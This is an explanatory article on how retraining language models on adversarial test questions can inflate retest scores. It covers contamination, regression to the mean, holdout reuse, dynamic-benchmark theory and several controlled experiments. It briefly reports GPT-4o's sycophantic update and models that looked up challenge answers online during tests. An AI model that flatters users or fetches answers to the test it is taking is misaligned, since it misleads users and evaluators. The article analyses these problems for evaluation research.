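# When AI models are retrained on the adversarial questions used to test them

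## Why a higher score after retraining can mislead

Some testers look for questions that a particular large language model gets wrong. If the developer then trains the model on those questions and it answers them correctly afterwards, its score rises. The model may have become better at the kind of reasoning the questions require, or it may have learned to answer those questions and little else.

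"Training away" is a descriptive name for an update that removes a model's failures on the tested questions without a matching gain on new questions that need the same skill. The field has no settled term for this, and researchers mostly write about it under related topics such as adversarial data collection and contamination.

### How developers train and change a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how AI models are usually trained. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model (the "weights") whenever it makes a mistake. Developers then refine the model in post-training, using supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on a specific set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.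 They typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, so test results shape a model well before anybody outside the company sees a score.

Companies can keep training a model after releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, in about a year, each with new post-training. The April 2025 update made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, although results on the company's own test sets had generally looked good. OpenAI's quickest remedy, which required no training, was to change the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. It did this late on a Sunday night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday.

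Anyone who tests or retests a chatbot is testing a whole system, which includes one or more models, a system prompt, content filters and often web access. An "update" here means any change to the model after a test, usually further training on new examples. The rest of the system can change too, and it is hard to tell from outside which part changed.

### What a benchmark estimates

A benchmark is a standard set of questions with a scoring rule. People usually care about a model's score on a few hundred school arithmetic problems, for example, because it might indicate how the model would do on other arithmetic problems.

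*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, formally defines this distinction. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a selection from that universe. NIST's analysts applied their methods to 22 models and three common benchmarks, and note that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

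How well a benchmark's questions represent the full range of possible questions depends on who chose them and how. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the ability in question. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items, and 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data. One of the reviewers' examples is a no-calculator mathematics exam, which uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers. Researchers often don't check whether a score supports a broader claim. An Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), opens with the complaint that they report benchmark results as if these were synonymous with general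 capabilities.

### Questions written to make a model fail

An adversarial item is a test question that someone wrote or chose because a particular model answers it wrongly. A challenge set is a fixed collection of items aimed at one known weakness. A dynamic benchmark is a test whose organisers replace or add items in rounds, usually to target the latest model.

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) built a web platform for producing adversarial examples. A person writes an example meant to fool a live model, and other people check that it is valid. The fooling rate is the share of attempts that yield a valid example the model gets wrong. It ranged from 33% to 44% across the platform's first four tasks.

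Adversarial questions are a deliberately biased sample. Language models of that period scored above 90% on two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but no more than 50% on the later rounds of an adversarially written test of the same ability. The low score shows where those models were weak, but not how often the weakness appears in ordinary use, and another model might do well on the same questions.

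### From failure to announced progress

The cycle that can produce a misleading score runs as follows.

1. A tester finds questions that the model gets wrong.
2. The tester publishes them or reports them to the developer.
3. The developer updates the model, with those questions or close relatives of them among the training examples.
4. Somebody runs the same questions again.
5. The score has gone up, and the developer or an onlooker announces progress.

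The best-known public example is the question of how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", to which users soon added "cranberry".

Developers can retrain models on test questions in good faith. Dynabench was designed to use the same data to test current models and train stronger ones, which Kiela and colleagues hoped would create a "virtuous cycle". In each round of the platform's hate-speech task, trained analysts wrote text that tricked a classifier, and the team then retrained it. After four rounds the classifier scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate suite of diagnostic tests, so in this case the benefit seems to have extended beyond the analysts' own examples. Kiela and colleagues also warned that "progress" could be cyclical, with question writers concentrating on one weakness while the improved models lose abilities they gained in earlier rounds.

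The problem arises in step 4 because the developer already has the questions by then. The model's score on them is therefore no longer a reliable estimate of how it would score on a wider set of questions.

### An invented example

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot how long twelve loaves take to bake, given that six loaves take 40 minutes and the oven has room for all twelve. The chatbot answers 80 minutes instead of 40. It lacks the skill of distinguishing things that happen at the same time from things that happen one after another. Questions about towels drying on a washing line or letters in the post require the same skill. An item family is a set of questions like these, which require the same skill but differ in wording, numbers or setting.

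The tester writes 40 questions of this kind that the chatbot fails every time, picks 20 at random and publishes them. These are exposed items, which could have reached the developer or the training data before the update. The tester keeps the other 20 private as sealed items. The tester also withholds 20 variants, which are versions of the published questions rewritten so that the times do add up. In one variant, a single baker shapes the loaves by hand, one at a time, so 80 minutes is correct. The chatbot passes nearly all the variants from the start because it always multiplies.

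| Correct answers out of 20 | Exposed items | Sealed items | Variants where times add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Afterwards, if the model memorised the answers | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Afterwards, if the model learned a narrow template | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Afterwards, if the model gained the skill | 19 | 17 | 19 |

Anyone who reruns only the published questions will see 20, 20 or 19 correct answers, and the model that gained the skill comes last.

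The simplest of these outcomes is memorisation, where the model reproduces answers it saw in training. A narrow template is harder to spot. The model has learned the rule "give back the first time mentioned", which works on every question about ovens and washing lines but fails when a baker works by hand. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) describes a real case of this kind from Honghua Zhang and colleagues, who trained an older language model, BERT, on logic puzzles. BERT came close to perfect accuracy on new puzzles sampled in the same way as the training puzzles. When the researchers drew puzzles from the same space by a slightly different method, its accuracy on the harder ones fell almost to chance.

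A model may also pass a question it used to fail for reasons unrelated to training. The developer may have connected a calculator, or added an instruction to the system prompt to check whether events overlap. A chatbot with web access may find the published answer. NIST has documented models that searched the internet for walkthroughs and answers to cybersecurity challenges during the test, which it classes as "solution contamination". In the table, web search would look the same as memorisation, with high marks on the exposed items and almost none on the sealed ones, whereas a better system prompt might look the same as a gain in skill. Sealed items show how widely an improvement applies, but other evidence is needed to find its cause.

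A score can also rise by chance. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, a model's behaviour varies between runs, and it might fail a task on one run that it passed on the run before. Keeping only the questions that a model failed turns this variation into a bias. Suppose a model gets each question in a large batch right 30% of the time, and a tester runs every question once and keeps the failures. The model's score on the kept questions is zero, but if the tester runs them again without retraining the model, it will get about 30% right. That is why the tester in the example kept only questions that the chatbot failed every time.

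### Contamination, and ordinary repair

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close equivalents, in a model's training data, whether or not anyone intended it. By this definition, a developer who trains on an adversarial item contaminates any later test that reuses it. Contamination usually happens, though, when a developer's data collection picks up a fixed public benchmark from the internet, perhaps without anyone noticing. That training doesn't target the model's failures, because nobody has looked at them yet. In training away, the developer finds the failures first and then updates the model. This produces scores from before and after the update, which look much more like the results of an experiment than a single inflated score does.

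Training on close equivalents of test questions can make a score misleading, as can training on exact copies. Fodor cites work by Li and Flanigan on "task contamination", where a model has learned the form and structure of a type of question. They found that it accounted for a difference of about 20 percentage points between GPT-3-series models' performance on older and newer benchmarks. Questions that no developer has seen protect against both accidental and deliberate contamination. NIST has launched a programme of independent evaluations on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

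Training on failures is normal engineering. A company whose chatbot gives customers a wrong answer should fix that answer. Anthropic advises teams that build AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) to turn user-reported failures into test cases, and to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Its engineers distinguish capability tests from regression tests. Capability tests measure what a system can do and should start with a low pass rate. Regression tests check that the system can still do what it could do before, and nearly every run should pass. Once a system does well on a capability test, the test can "graduate" into the regression suite.

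Once a developer trains a model on an adversarial question, that question becomes a regression test rather than a capability test. A pass then confirms that the repair has held, which is useful to know. Disputes over what else it proves arise when someone treats the result as a measure of capability.

### Fodor's case against reading competence off benchmarks

Fodor, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, extends the worry from retests to benchmarks in general. He argues that a benchmark is meant to measure performance on tasks "similar, but not identical" to the ones it contains, so a high score means little without independent reason to think it predicts performance on those other tasks. He finds that few benchmark designers offer evidence that a good score correlates with success at anything outside the test. Developers also fit their models to the leading benchmarks, and Goodhart's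 law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Fodor draws an analogy with coaching for IQ tests. People who practise parts of a test do better on those parts, but their scores become less useful for predicting how they will do on other tasks. He expects the effect to be stronger in language models, because a developer can adapt a model to a task far more thoroughly than a tutor can adapt a pupil. He cites experiments in which Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the training portions of question-answering and reading datasets. Performance doubled, but fine-tuning on some benchmarks lowered scores on others.

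Fodor also makes a stronger claim, that language models lack robust competence in many language and reasoning tasks and rely on surface regularities. His evidence for this is dated, since it comes from models such as BERT, GPT-4 and o1-preview. He extended the claim to newer reasoning models largely on theoretical grounds, because hardly any independent evaluations of them existed in February 2025. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, objects to arguments of this kind, in which researchers show that current models fail on sufficiently large toy problems, infer a fundamental limitation, and conclude that success elsewhere must come from memorised examples or heuristics. The essay notes that each such line of work has met with standard replies. The Oxford thesis gives another reason not to dismiss scores entirely. It estimates underlying capabilities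 from a large set of leaderboard results, and these estimates predicted performance on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than those from models based on scaling laws.

So scores do help predict performance on unseen tests, but how much competence they reflect is an empirical question, and the answer changes from one generation of models to the next. Fodor's more modest point, that a higher score does not by itself establish general competence, requires no assumption about what any model can do. It applies most strongly to a retest after an update, when the developer has already had access to the test questions.

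## What theory says about repeated testing and retraining

### Gains without any update

Retesting a model only on the questions it failed can introduce a large bias. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, independently on each run. It fails about 200 on the first run, and without any update it will pass about 160 of those on a second. It would also fail about 160 of the 800 questions it passed before, so its score on the full set would stay near 800, but a tester who kept only the first run's failures would not see these new ones.

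Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it affects people too. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) gives the example of a class that sat two exams. A student who did unusually well on the first, partly through luck, will on average score closer to their real level on the second. *Interpreting gains and losses in conceptual test using Item Response Theory* (2015) estimates that when students with a true score of 50% retake a physics test, nearly 18% of answers switch from right to wrong and as many switch from wrong to right, even though the students' knowledge has not changed.

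The size of the effect depends on how much the model's answers vary between runs. If every question has the same pass rate, the model is expected to pass that share of the questions it failed when they are rerun. If pass rates differ between questions, with mean μ and variance σ², the expected share falls to μ − σ²/(1 − μ).

| Pass rates across 1,000 questions | Failures on the first run | Failures that pass on an unchanged rerun |
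|---|---|---|
| All at 80% | 200 | 160 |
| All at 50% | 500 | 250 |
| All at 2% | 980 | 20 |
| 600 at 100%, 400 at 50% | 200 | 100 |
| 800 at 100%, 200 at 0% | 200 | 0 |

A model that scores 800 on the first run might therefore pass 160 of the questions it failed on a second run, or 100, or none. It will pass none of them if its result on each question is always the same.

Repeated screening removes most of the questions that a model failed only by chance. For example, if a model always fails 200 questions and has an 80% chance of passing each of the other 800, one run produces about 360 failures, and the model will pass about 128 of those on a rerun. If the tester keeps only questions that the model fails three times in a row, about 206 remain, and the model will pass about five of them on another run.

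*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how much the answers of four small open models vary by asking each model the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. Llama 3 got 906 questions wrong every time and 524 right every time, with an overall accuracy of 37%. Based on these counts, if an unchanged Llama 3 were retested on the questions it failed in a single run, it would pass at most about 11% of them. For Qwen 2.5, whose answers varied less, the limit is about 6%. So the 80% example is extreme, at least for small models on this kind of test.

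Cacioli also compared each model with a newer version. Llama 3.1 was only 1.6 points more accurate than Llama 3 overall, but some questions changed much more. Excluding questions that showed no variation in either version, there were 454 that Llama 3 had answered correctly no more than a fifth of the time. Of these, 163 reliably improved and none got worse. Of the 187 that Llama 3 had nearly always answered correctly, 105 got worse and none improved. Retesting only the old failures would therefore have greatly overstated the improvement. Regression to the mean explains only part of this pattern, because Llama 3.1 got worse at physics but better at law, economics and psychology.

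Variation matters most when scores are close to zero. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions that its organisers screened against leading models. Models still scored above zero, which *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) attributes to noise in their answers. The paper cautions that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

Graders can also vary. In the *EvoWeb* (2026) benchmark, coding agents extend a web application through a series of requests. When the researchers reran tests that an application had failed earlier, 29% got a better verdict. Some of these changes came from repairs the agents had made since the first run, but some came from variation in the automated judge that gave both verdicts.

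### How a test leaks through its scores

A developer can also inflate a test score without training on the test questions, by using the scores to choose between versions of a model. For example, a developer might have 20 versions that would each get 50% of all possible questions right. On a test of 400 questions, chance alone moves each score by about 2.5 percentage points in either direction. If the versions' errors are independent and the developer picks the one with the highest score, that score will be nearly 55% on average.

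Statisticians can allow for this if the developer fixes the list of versions in advance. With k versions and n questions, the largest error then grows only slowly with k, roughly as √(log k / n). Correcting for it is much harder when each new version depends on the scores of earlier ones. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began the formal study of this situation.

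Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how repeated testing can inflate a score, using an attack on a machine-learning competition. A participant who has to guess n hidden yes-or-no answers submits k lists of random guesses, keeps the lists that scored better than 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each answer. Each kept list matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these slight advantages. The final score beats chance by an amount that grows as √(k/n), although the participant knows nothing about the subject. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 answers counted towards the public leaderboard. The vote scored far better than guessing on those 4,000 and no better than guessing on the remaining 8,000.

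The same thing can happen to an analyst who isn't trying to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and another 10,000 in a holdout set, which is data kept aside for checking results. Every example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could truly be more than 50% accurate. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, used the holdout set to confirm each one, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets, because the analyst had picked attributes whose chance correlations agreed in the two sets and then used the same holdout set to measure accuracy.

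Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to restrict what the analyst can learn from each check. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout set:

1. The analyst asks for the average value of some quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. Thresholdout compares the average on the training set with the average on the holdout set.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
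4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise limits how much any single holdout example can influence an answer, so the analyst can't tailor a classifier to individual examples. The number of valid checks can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, n, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, describes this cap as a limitation. Some cap may be unavoidable for a method that has to answer every query. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs, based on standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive queries from an adversary who knows the true distribution.

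Blum and Hardt get around this barrier by revealing less about the scores. Their Ladder mechanism reports a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, a participant can see at most about 20 improvements, however many submissions they make. The proof counts the possible histories of feedback. Each history is determined by which submissions brought an improvement and what the rounded scores were, so relatively few histories are possible. Each history leads to one next submission, so relatively few submissions could ever arise, and the test set is large enough to score all of them accurately at once.

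With the best choice of margin, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this bound by at most about a quarter, whereas the bias from the random-guessing attack on an ordinary leaderboard can grow tenfold. However, the bound applies to each account separately. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls.

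In practice, repeated submissions to a leaderboard don't necessarily lead to bad overfitting. Blum and Hardt reran a real contest from Kaggle, a competition platform, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. They found little overfitting, and the Ladder ranked the teams almost exactly as Kaggle had. They suggest that participants who only check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

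### Three rounds of retraining, and then a possible stall

In adversarial data collection, developers score a model and also use its failures as training data. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) asked whether models would keep improving over many rounds of this process.

Their formal model starts with a distribution D, which represents all the questions of interest and how often each comes up. A classifier's risk is the probability that it gets a question drawn from D wrong. A perfect classifier exists, but the developers can only be sure of getting the risk down to ε, say 1%, on whatever mixture of questions they train on.

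1. The developers train a classifier on the current mixture of questions.
2. Annotators find everything in D that this classifier gets wrong.
3. The organisers add those failures to the mixture, with equal weight for the starting data and for each batch of failures so far.
4. The developers train a new classifier on the new mixture, and the cycle repeats.

All the classifiers vote on each question at the end. The aim is a risk far below ε, since the last 1% may contain questions that matter a great deal in practice.

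If training were perfect, three classifiers would be enough to remove every error. None would repeat a mistake from an earlier batch, so no two would fail the same question and the majority would always be right. With imperfect training, mistakes can recur, but only rarely. The second classifier's risk on its training mixture is at most ε, and half of that mixture is the first classifier's failures, so it can repeat at most a fraction 2ε of them. If the starting data match D, the first classifier fails at most a fraction ε of all questions, so both fail at most 2ε². The same reasoning gives 3ε² for the first and third classifiers, and 6ε² for the second and third. The majority is wrong only when at least two classifiers are, so its risk is at most the sum of these bounds, 11ε².

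A bound of 11ε² is a large improvement over ε when ε is small. For example, it is 0.11% when ε is 1%. If ε is above 1/11, or about 9%, the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement because 11ε² is larger than ε. If the distribution of the starting data differs from D, the bound increases by 8ε times the distance between the two distributions.

Further rounds may bring little more improvement. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds and any weighting of the batches or votes, the risk can remain at ε²/8 or higher. Their proof constructs a bad case, which for ε = 1% has 80,000 equally likely questions. Each classifier fails 200 of them, of which 199 are its own and one is shared by every classifier. The shared question makes up only 0.5% of each batch that the annotators return, so the next classifier can fail it again and stay within its 1% error limit. After 200 classifiers,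 later ones repeat the mistakes of whichever earlier classifier has the least weight in the mixture. By then that weight is so small that a new classifier can fail every question in that earlier classifier's batch and still stay within the limit. Because every classifier fails the shared question, any weighted vote among them fails it too.

The proof shows that progress can stall, but not that it must. Also, 11ε² is 88 times ε²/8, so more rounds could still help by a constant factor.

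Shirali and colleagues then tried a more elaborate design with nine classifiers in three groups of three. Each group's majority vote counts as a single classifier, and its failures go into the training mixtures of later groups. The table gives the bounds for starting data that match D.

| Design | Classifiers | Highest possible risk | Risk at which it can get stuck | Both at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
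| One chain of rounds | 3 | 11ε² | ε²/8 | 0.11% and 0.00125% |
| Hierarchical | 9 | 543ε³ | ε³/2 | 0.054% and 0.00005% |

The bad case in the last row rules out the hope that a second layer would square the risk again, to the order of ε⁴. Because of the constants, the hierarchical guarantee is better than the simple one only if ε is below about 2%. The hierarchical approach also needs nine rounds of annotation, which have to happen in sequence because annotators working on separate chains might find the same weaknesses. A third layer would take 27 rounds, and the longest experiment that Shirali and colleagues knew of, in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), ran for 20.

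To find out whether stalling happens outside a contrived proof, they simulated the simple design on two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten categories) and SNLI (pairs of sentences, labelled by whether one follows from the other). They first trained a base model and kept only the examples it classified correctly, so that zero error was possible. They ran 100 simulations on the images and 50 on the sentences, each time giving more weight to the examples that the latest classifier got wrong. The majority vote never settled at zero error, and on the images, runs that started badly tended to stay bad. The more the errors in the early rounds resembled the theoretical bad case, the higher the final risk, with a correlation of 0.46 for images and 0.68 for sentences. This is decent evidence that the proof identifies a real mechanism. But the networks were tiny, with 40,000 and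 120,000 parameters, and a program that looked up every error stood in for the annotators.

### Wrong answers in the test

The bounds above assume that every question is labelled correctly. Shirali and colleagues also consider the case where a fraction δ of the questions have random labels, for instance because annotators disagree. No classifier can do better than chance on these questions, so they keep appearing among the failures. If δ is 5% and ε is 1%, the first classifier fails half of the randomly labelled questions, which is 2.5% of all questions, and its other failures are at most 1% of all questions. The randomly labelled questions therefore make up at least 71% of the failures. After one round, they make up at least 38% of the training mixture, up from 5%. Their share remains substantial for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε, and classifiers may get worse at the ordinary questions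 as a result.

Something similar seems to have happened in Humanity's Last Exam, because a wrong answer key makes a correct response look like a failure. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from the exam had incorrect or unphysical reference answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that, after the exam was revised, the accuracy of eight leading models rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. A developer who trained a model on the incorrect answers would teach it mistakes.

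Developers can screen for this. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing training questions on which a strong model did worse than a weak one, because their reference answers were more likely to be wrong. It also describes removing questions that a model could guess and those that the starting model already solved often.

### Where language models depart from these assumptions

Shirali and colleagues assume in their theoretical model that annotators return every failure, each in proportion to how often it occurs. Real testers find only a small, uneven selection of failures, and they find fewer as models improve. Kiela and colleagues note that in the later rounds of one adversarial test of inference, fewer than one in ten attempts by crowd workers produced a verified error.

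The theory also deals with whole distributions rather than finite samples. In it, a developer can't memorise 20 published puzzles and then fail the next 20, because the training data already include every puzzle the classifier fails. Progress in this model stalls because of forgetting and tolerated errors, so the bounds don't estimate how often a real update fixes only the questions that testers published.

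Companies usually release one model, whereas the 11ε² guarantee is for a vote among three. Only a third of the third classifier's training mixture is the starting data, so that classifier alone could have a risk of up to 3ε on the starting data, three times the limit for the first classifier. Retraining on failures could therefore make a single model worse at ordinary questions even as the vote improves. A company could also lower ε by using better pre-training data or a larger model, and halving ε cuts the ε²/8 floor to a quarter of its value.

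The guarantees for Thresholdout and the Ladder require that the test questions be a random sample and that their answers stay hidden. Adversarial questions are not a random sample of ordinary use, and once a tester publishes them with their answers, limiting the feedback on scores no longer protects the test. Secret questions drawn at random from one family of questions would meet both conditions, but the guarantees would then cover only that family.

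## Controlled experiments on retraining with adversarial questions

Researchers who control a model's training data can measure how far a fix extends. They retrain the model on adversarial questions and then test it on new questions, including altered and ordinary ones. The main experiments date from 2017 to 2021 and used single-task models that were tiny by current standards, so the effect sizes may not carry over to chatbots. But these experiments had control groups, which outsiders lack when a company updates a chatbot, and several of the later studies reran earlier tests on newer models.

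### Distracting sentences in a reading test

SQuAD is a dataset of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. A model answers each question by picking out words from the paragraph. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) made these questions harder with a procedure called AddSent, which adds one distracting sentence to the end of each paragraph.

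1. A program changed key words in the question, replacing names and numbers with similar ones and some other words with their opposites.
2. It took a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list, on which the fake answer for any person was "Jeff Dean".
3. It combined the altered question and the fake answer into a statement.
4. Crowd workers corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the true answer.
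5. AddSent tried the remaining sentences on the model and kept the one that produced the worst answer.

One paragraph said that John Elway played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. A sentence added to it gave quarterback Jeff Dean's jersey number in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a model that had correctly answered Elway now answered Dean. Adding such sentences lowered the average F1 score of 16 published models from 75.4 to 36.4. F1 measures the word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5, mostly because of mistakes unrelated to the added sentences.

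Jia and Liang then retrained one of the models, BiDAF. They generated a distractor for every training question, skipping the crowd workers to save money, and trained BiDAF from scratch on these and the original data. As a control, they trained a second copy on the original data alone.

| F1 score on 1,000 test questions | Control | Retrained with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| No distractor | 75.8 | 75.1 |
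| AddSent distractor | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Altered distractor | 34.3 | 39.2 |

For the last row, Jia and Liang changed the list of fake answers, so that "Jeff Dean" became "Charles Babbage", and put the distractor at the start of the paragraph instead of the end. The altered distractors were no harder for the control model, but the retrained model kept only about a seventh of the 35.6 points it had gained on the familiar ones. Jia and Liang suggest that it had just learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. They made both changes at once, so their result doesn't show how much each contributed.

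The test questions were new to the retrained model, so it can't have memorised the answers. A tester who wrote hundreds of new questions and used the original program to add distractors would have found a large, consistent and misleading improvement.

### Sentences with the same words and different meanings

A fix can also be partly general. In natural language inference, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were using the shortcut of answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. This gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

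The challenge set HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. This shortcut, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right answer on half the templates and the wrong answer on the other half. Four models trained on MNLI, a standard dataset, were nearly always right when the shortcut was right. When it was wrong, they mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would give 50%. MNLI probably encouraged the shortcut, because it contains 2,158 examples that support it and only 261 that contradict it.

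McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs from the same 30 templates to MNLI's 392,702 training examples. The retrained models did very well on HANS, except for one that ignores word order and so could not handle some templates. MNLI scores rose by 0.3 points for BERT and one other model, but fell by 3.1 and 6.4 points for the remaining two.

The models might have memorised the templates, so the researchers repeated the experiment with some templates left out of training. BERT did well on some of these, such as sentences beginning with "certainly" or "probably", but it scored 0% on passive sentences where the correct answer was yes. The training data still contained many passive sentences where the correct answer was no, and BERT had probably learned to answer no to all of them. Before the retraining it had answered the yes questions correctly, so the retraining replaced a shortcut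 of answering yes with one of answering no.

Results were more encouraging on a dataset from other researchers. It used a different vocabulary from HANS and tested comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog, which HANS does not contain. Retraining on HANS-like examples improved BERT's accuracy greatly on the dataset's short sentences and modestly on its long ones.

This fix may have gone further than BiDAF's because the HANS examples were more varied. BiDAF could avoid every distractor in the same way, but the HANS templates require different answers for sentences that look alike. Dynabench's hate-speech project used the same idea. Kiela and colleagues report that in three of the four rounds, its writers made small edits to about half their entries to change the correct answer, partly to keep the classifier from overfitting to a small group of writers.

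### When a hundred examples close the gap

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, used a four-step method based on retraining to find out why a challenge set is hard.

1. Train a model on an ordinary dataset.
2. Measure the gap between its scores on ordinary questions and on the challenge set.
3. Continue training it on a small number of challenge examples, and stop when its ordinary score no longer improves.
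4. Measure both scores again, using challenge questions that were not part of the training.

They distinguish three outcomes.

| Outcome | Interpretation | Challenge sets |
|---|---|---|
| The gap closes and the ordinary score holds | The original training data lacked variety | Word overlap, negation |
| Neither score changes much | The model has a more basic weakness | Spelling errors, length mismatch |
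| The ordinary score falls | The challenge examples conflict in some way with the ordinary ones | Numerical reasoning, distracting sentences |

The first five challenge sets are "stress tests" for inference. The word-overlap set adds "and true is true" to the end of the second sentence, and the negation set adds "and false is not true". One model, ESIM, needed only 100 examples from either set to close more than 90% of the gap. Neither ESIM nor a second model improved much on spelling errors, and a version of ESIM that processed individual letters did no better. The length-mismatch result is less informative because ESIM's gap was only 2.5% before retraining.

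On numerical reasoning, ESIM closed the whole gap after retraining on 100 examples, but its score on ordinary questions fell substantially. A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from so few examples, so Liu and colleagues looked for another explanation. They found that a program with three simple rules could score over 80%. For example, 35% of the questions had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and the answer to 95% of those was "neutral".

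The gap could close this quickly for two reasons. The model may already have had the skill and needed only a few examples to learn when to use it, in which case it should also do better on other questions that need the skill. Or it may have learned a cue that works only on this challenge set. Liu and colleagues favour the first explanation for word overlap and negation, but every question within each of those sets contains the same added phrase. A model that learned to ignore "and false is not true" would close the negation gap without getting better at other negations.

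A drop in a retrained model's score on ordinary questions suggests that it learned a shortcut, but a steady score doesn't rule one out. Jia and Liang's retrained BiDAF closed nearly 90% of its gap and lost only 0.7 points on ordinary questions, which looks like the first outcome in the table. When Liu and colleagues continued training BiDAF on 400 of the distractor questions, it closed about 60% of the gap, but its ordinary score fell by 7%. The difference probably comes from the training method, as Jia and Liang mixed the distractors with the original data, while Liu and colleagues used distractor questions alone. Mixing in ordinary data can therefore keep the ordinary score steady even when the fix is narrow, so checking only for side effects can miss the problem.

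### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

The challenge sets above came from fixed procedures, whereas people can change tactics when a model improves. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues paid crowd workers to write inference questions over three rounds. Each worker saw a passage and a required answer, and wrote a statement that followed from the passage, contradicted it, or did neither, depending on that answer. The model answered immediately, and if it was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Other workers then checked the statements the model had got wrong.

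The target was BERT in round 1 and several versions of RoBERTa, a stronger model, in rounds 2 and 3. The researchers trained each round's target on the data from earlier rounds. They collected 162,865 training examples, including some that the target had answered correctly, and 3,200 test questions, all of which it had answered incorrectly. BERT's results show how much each round's training data helped with each round's test, on which guessing would score 33%.

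| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | SNLI (ordinary test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 91.3% |
| With round 1 added | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 91.3% |
| With rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 90.9% |
| With rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 90.9% |

Each round's training data helped the most, or nearly the most, with questions from that round. The round 1 data raised BERT's score by 44.2 points on the round 1 test, but by only 3.7 on the round 2 test and 0.5 on the round 3 test. The 44.2-point rise is inflated, because the organisers had kept the questions BERT failed and so its score started at zero. RoBERTa scored 47.6% on the same test after training on the same ordinary data, without any adversarial examples. Some of the benefit did carry over between rounds, as the round 2 data added another 13.1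 points on the round 1 test.

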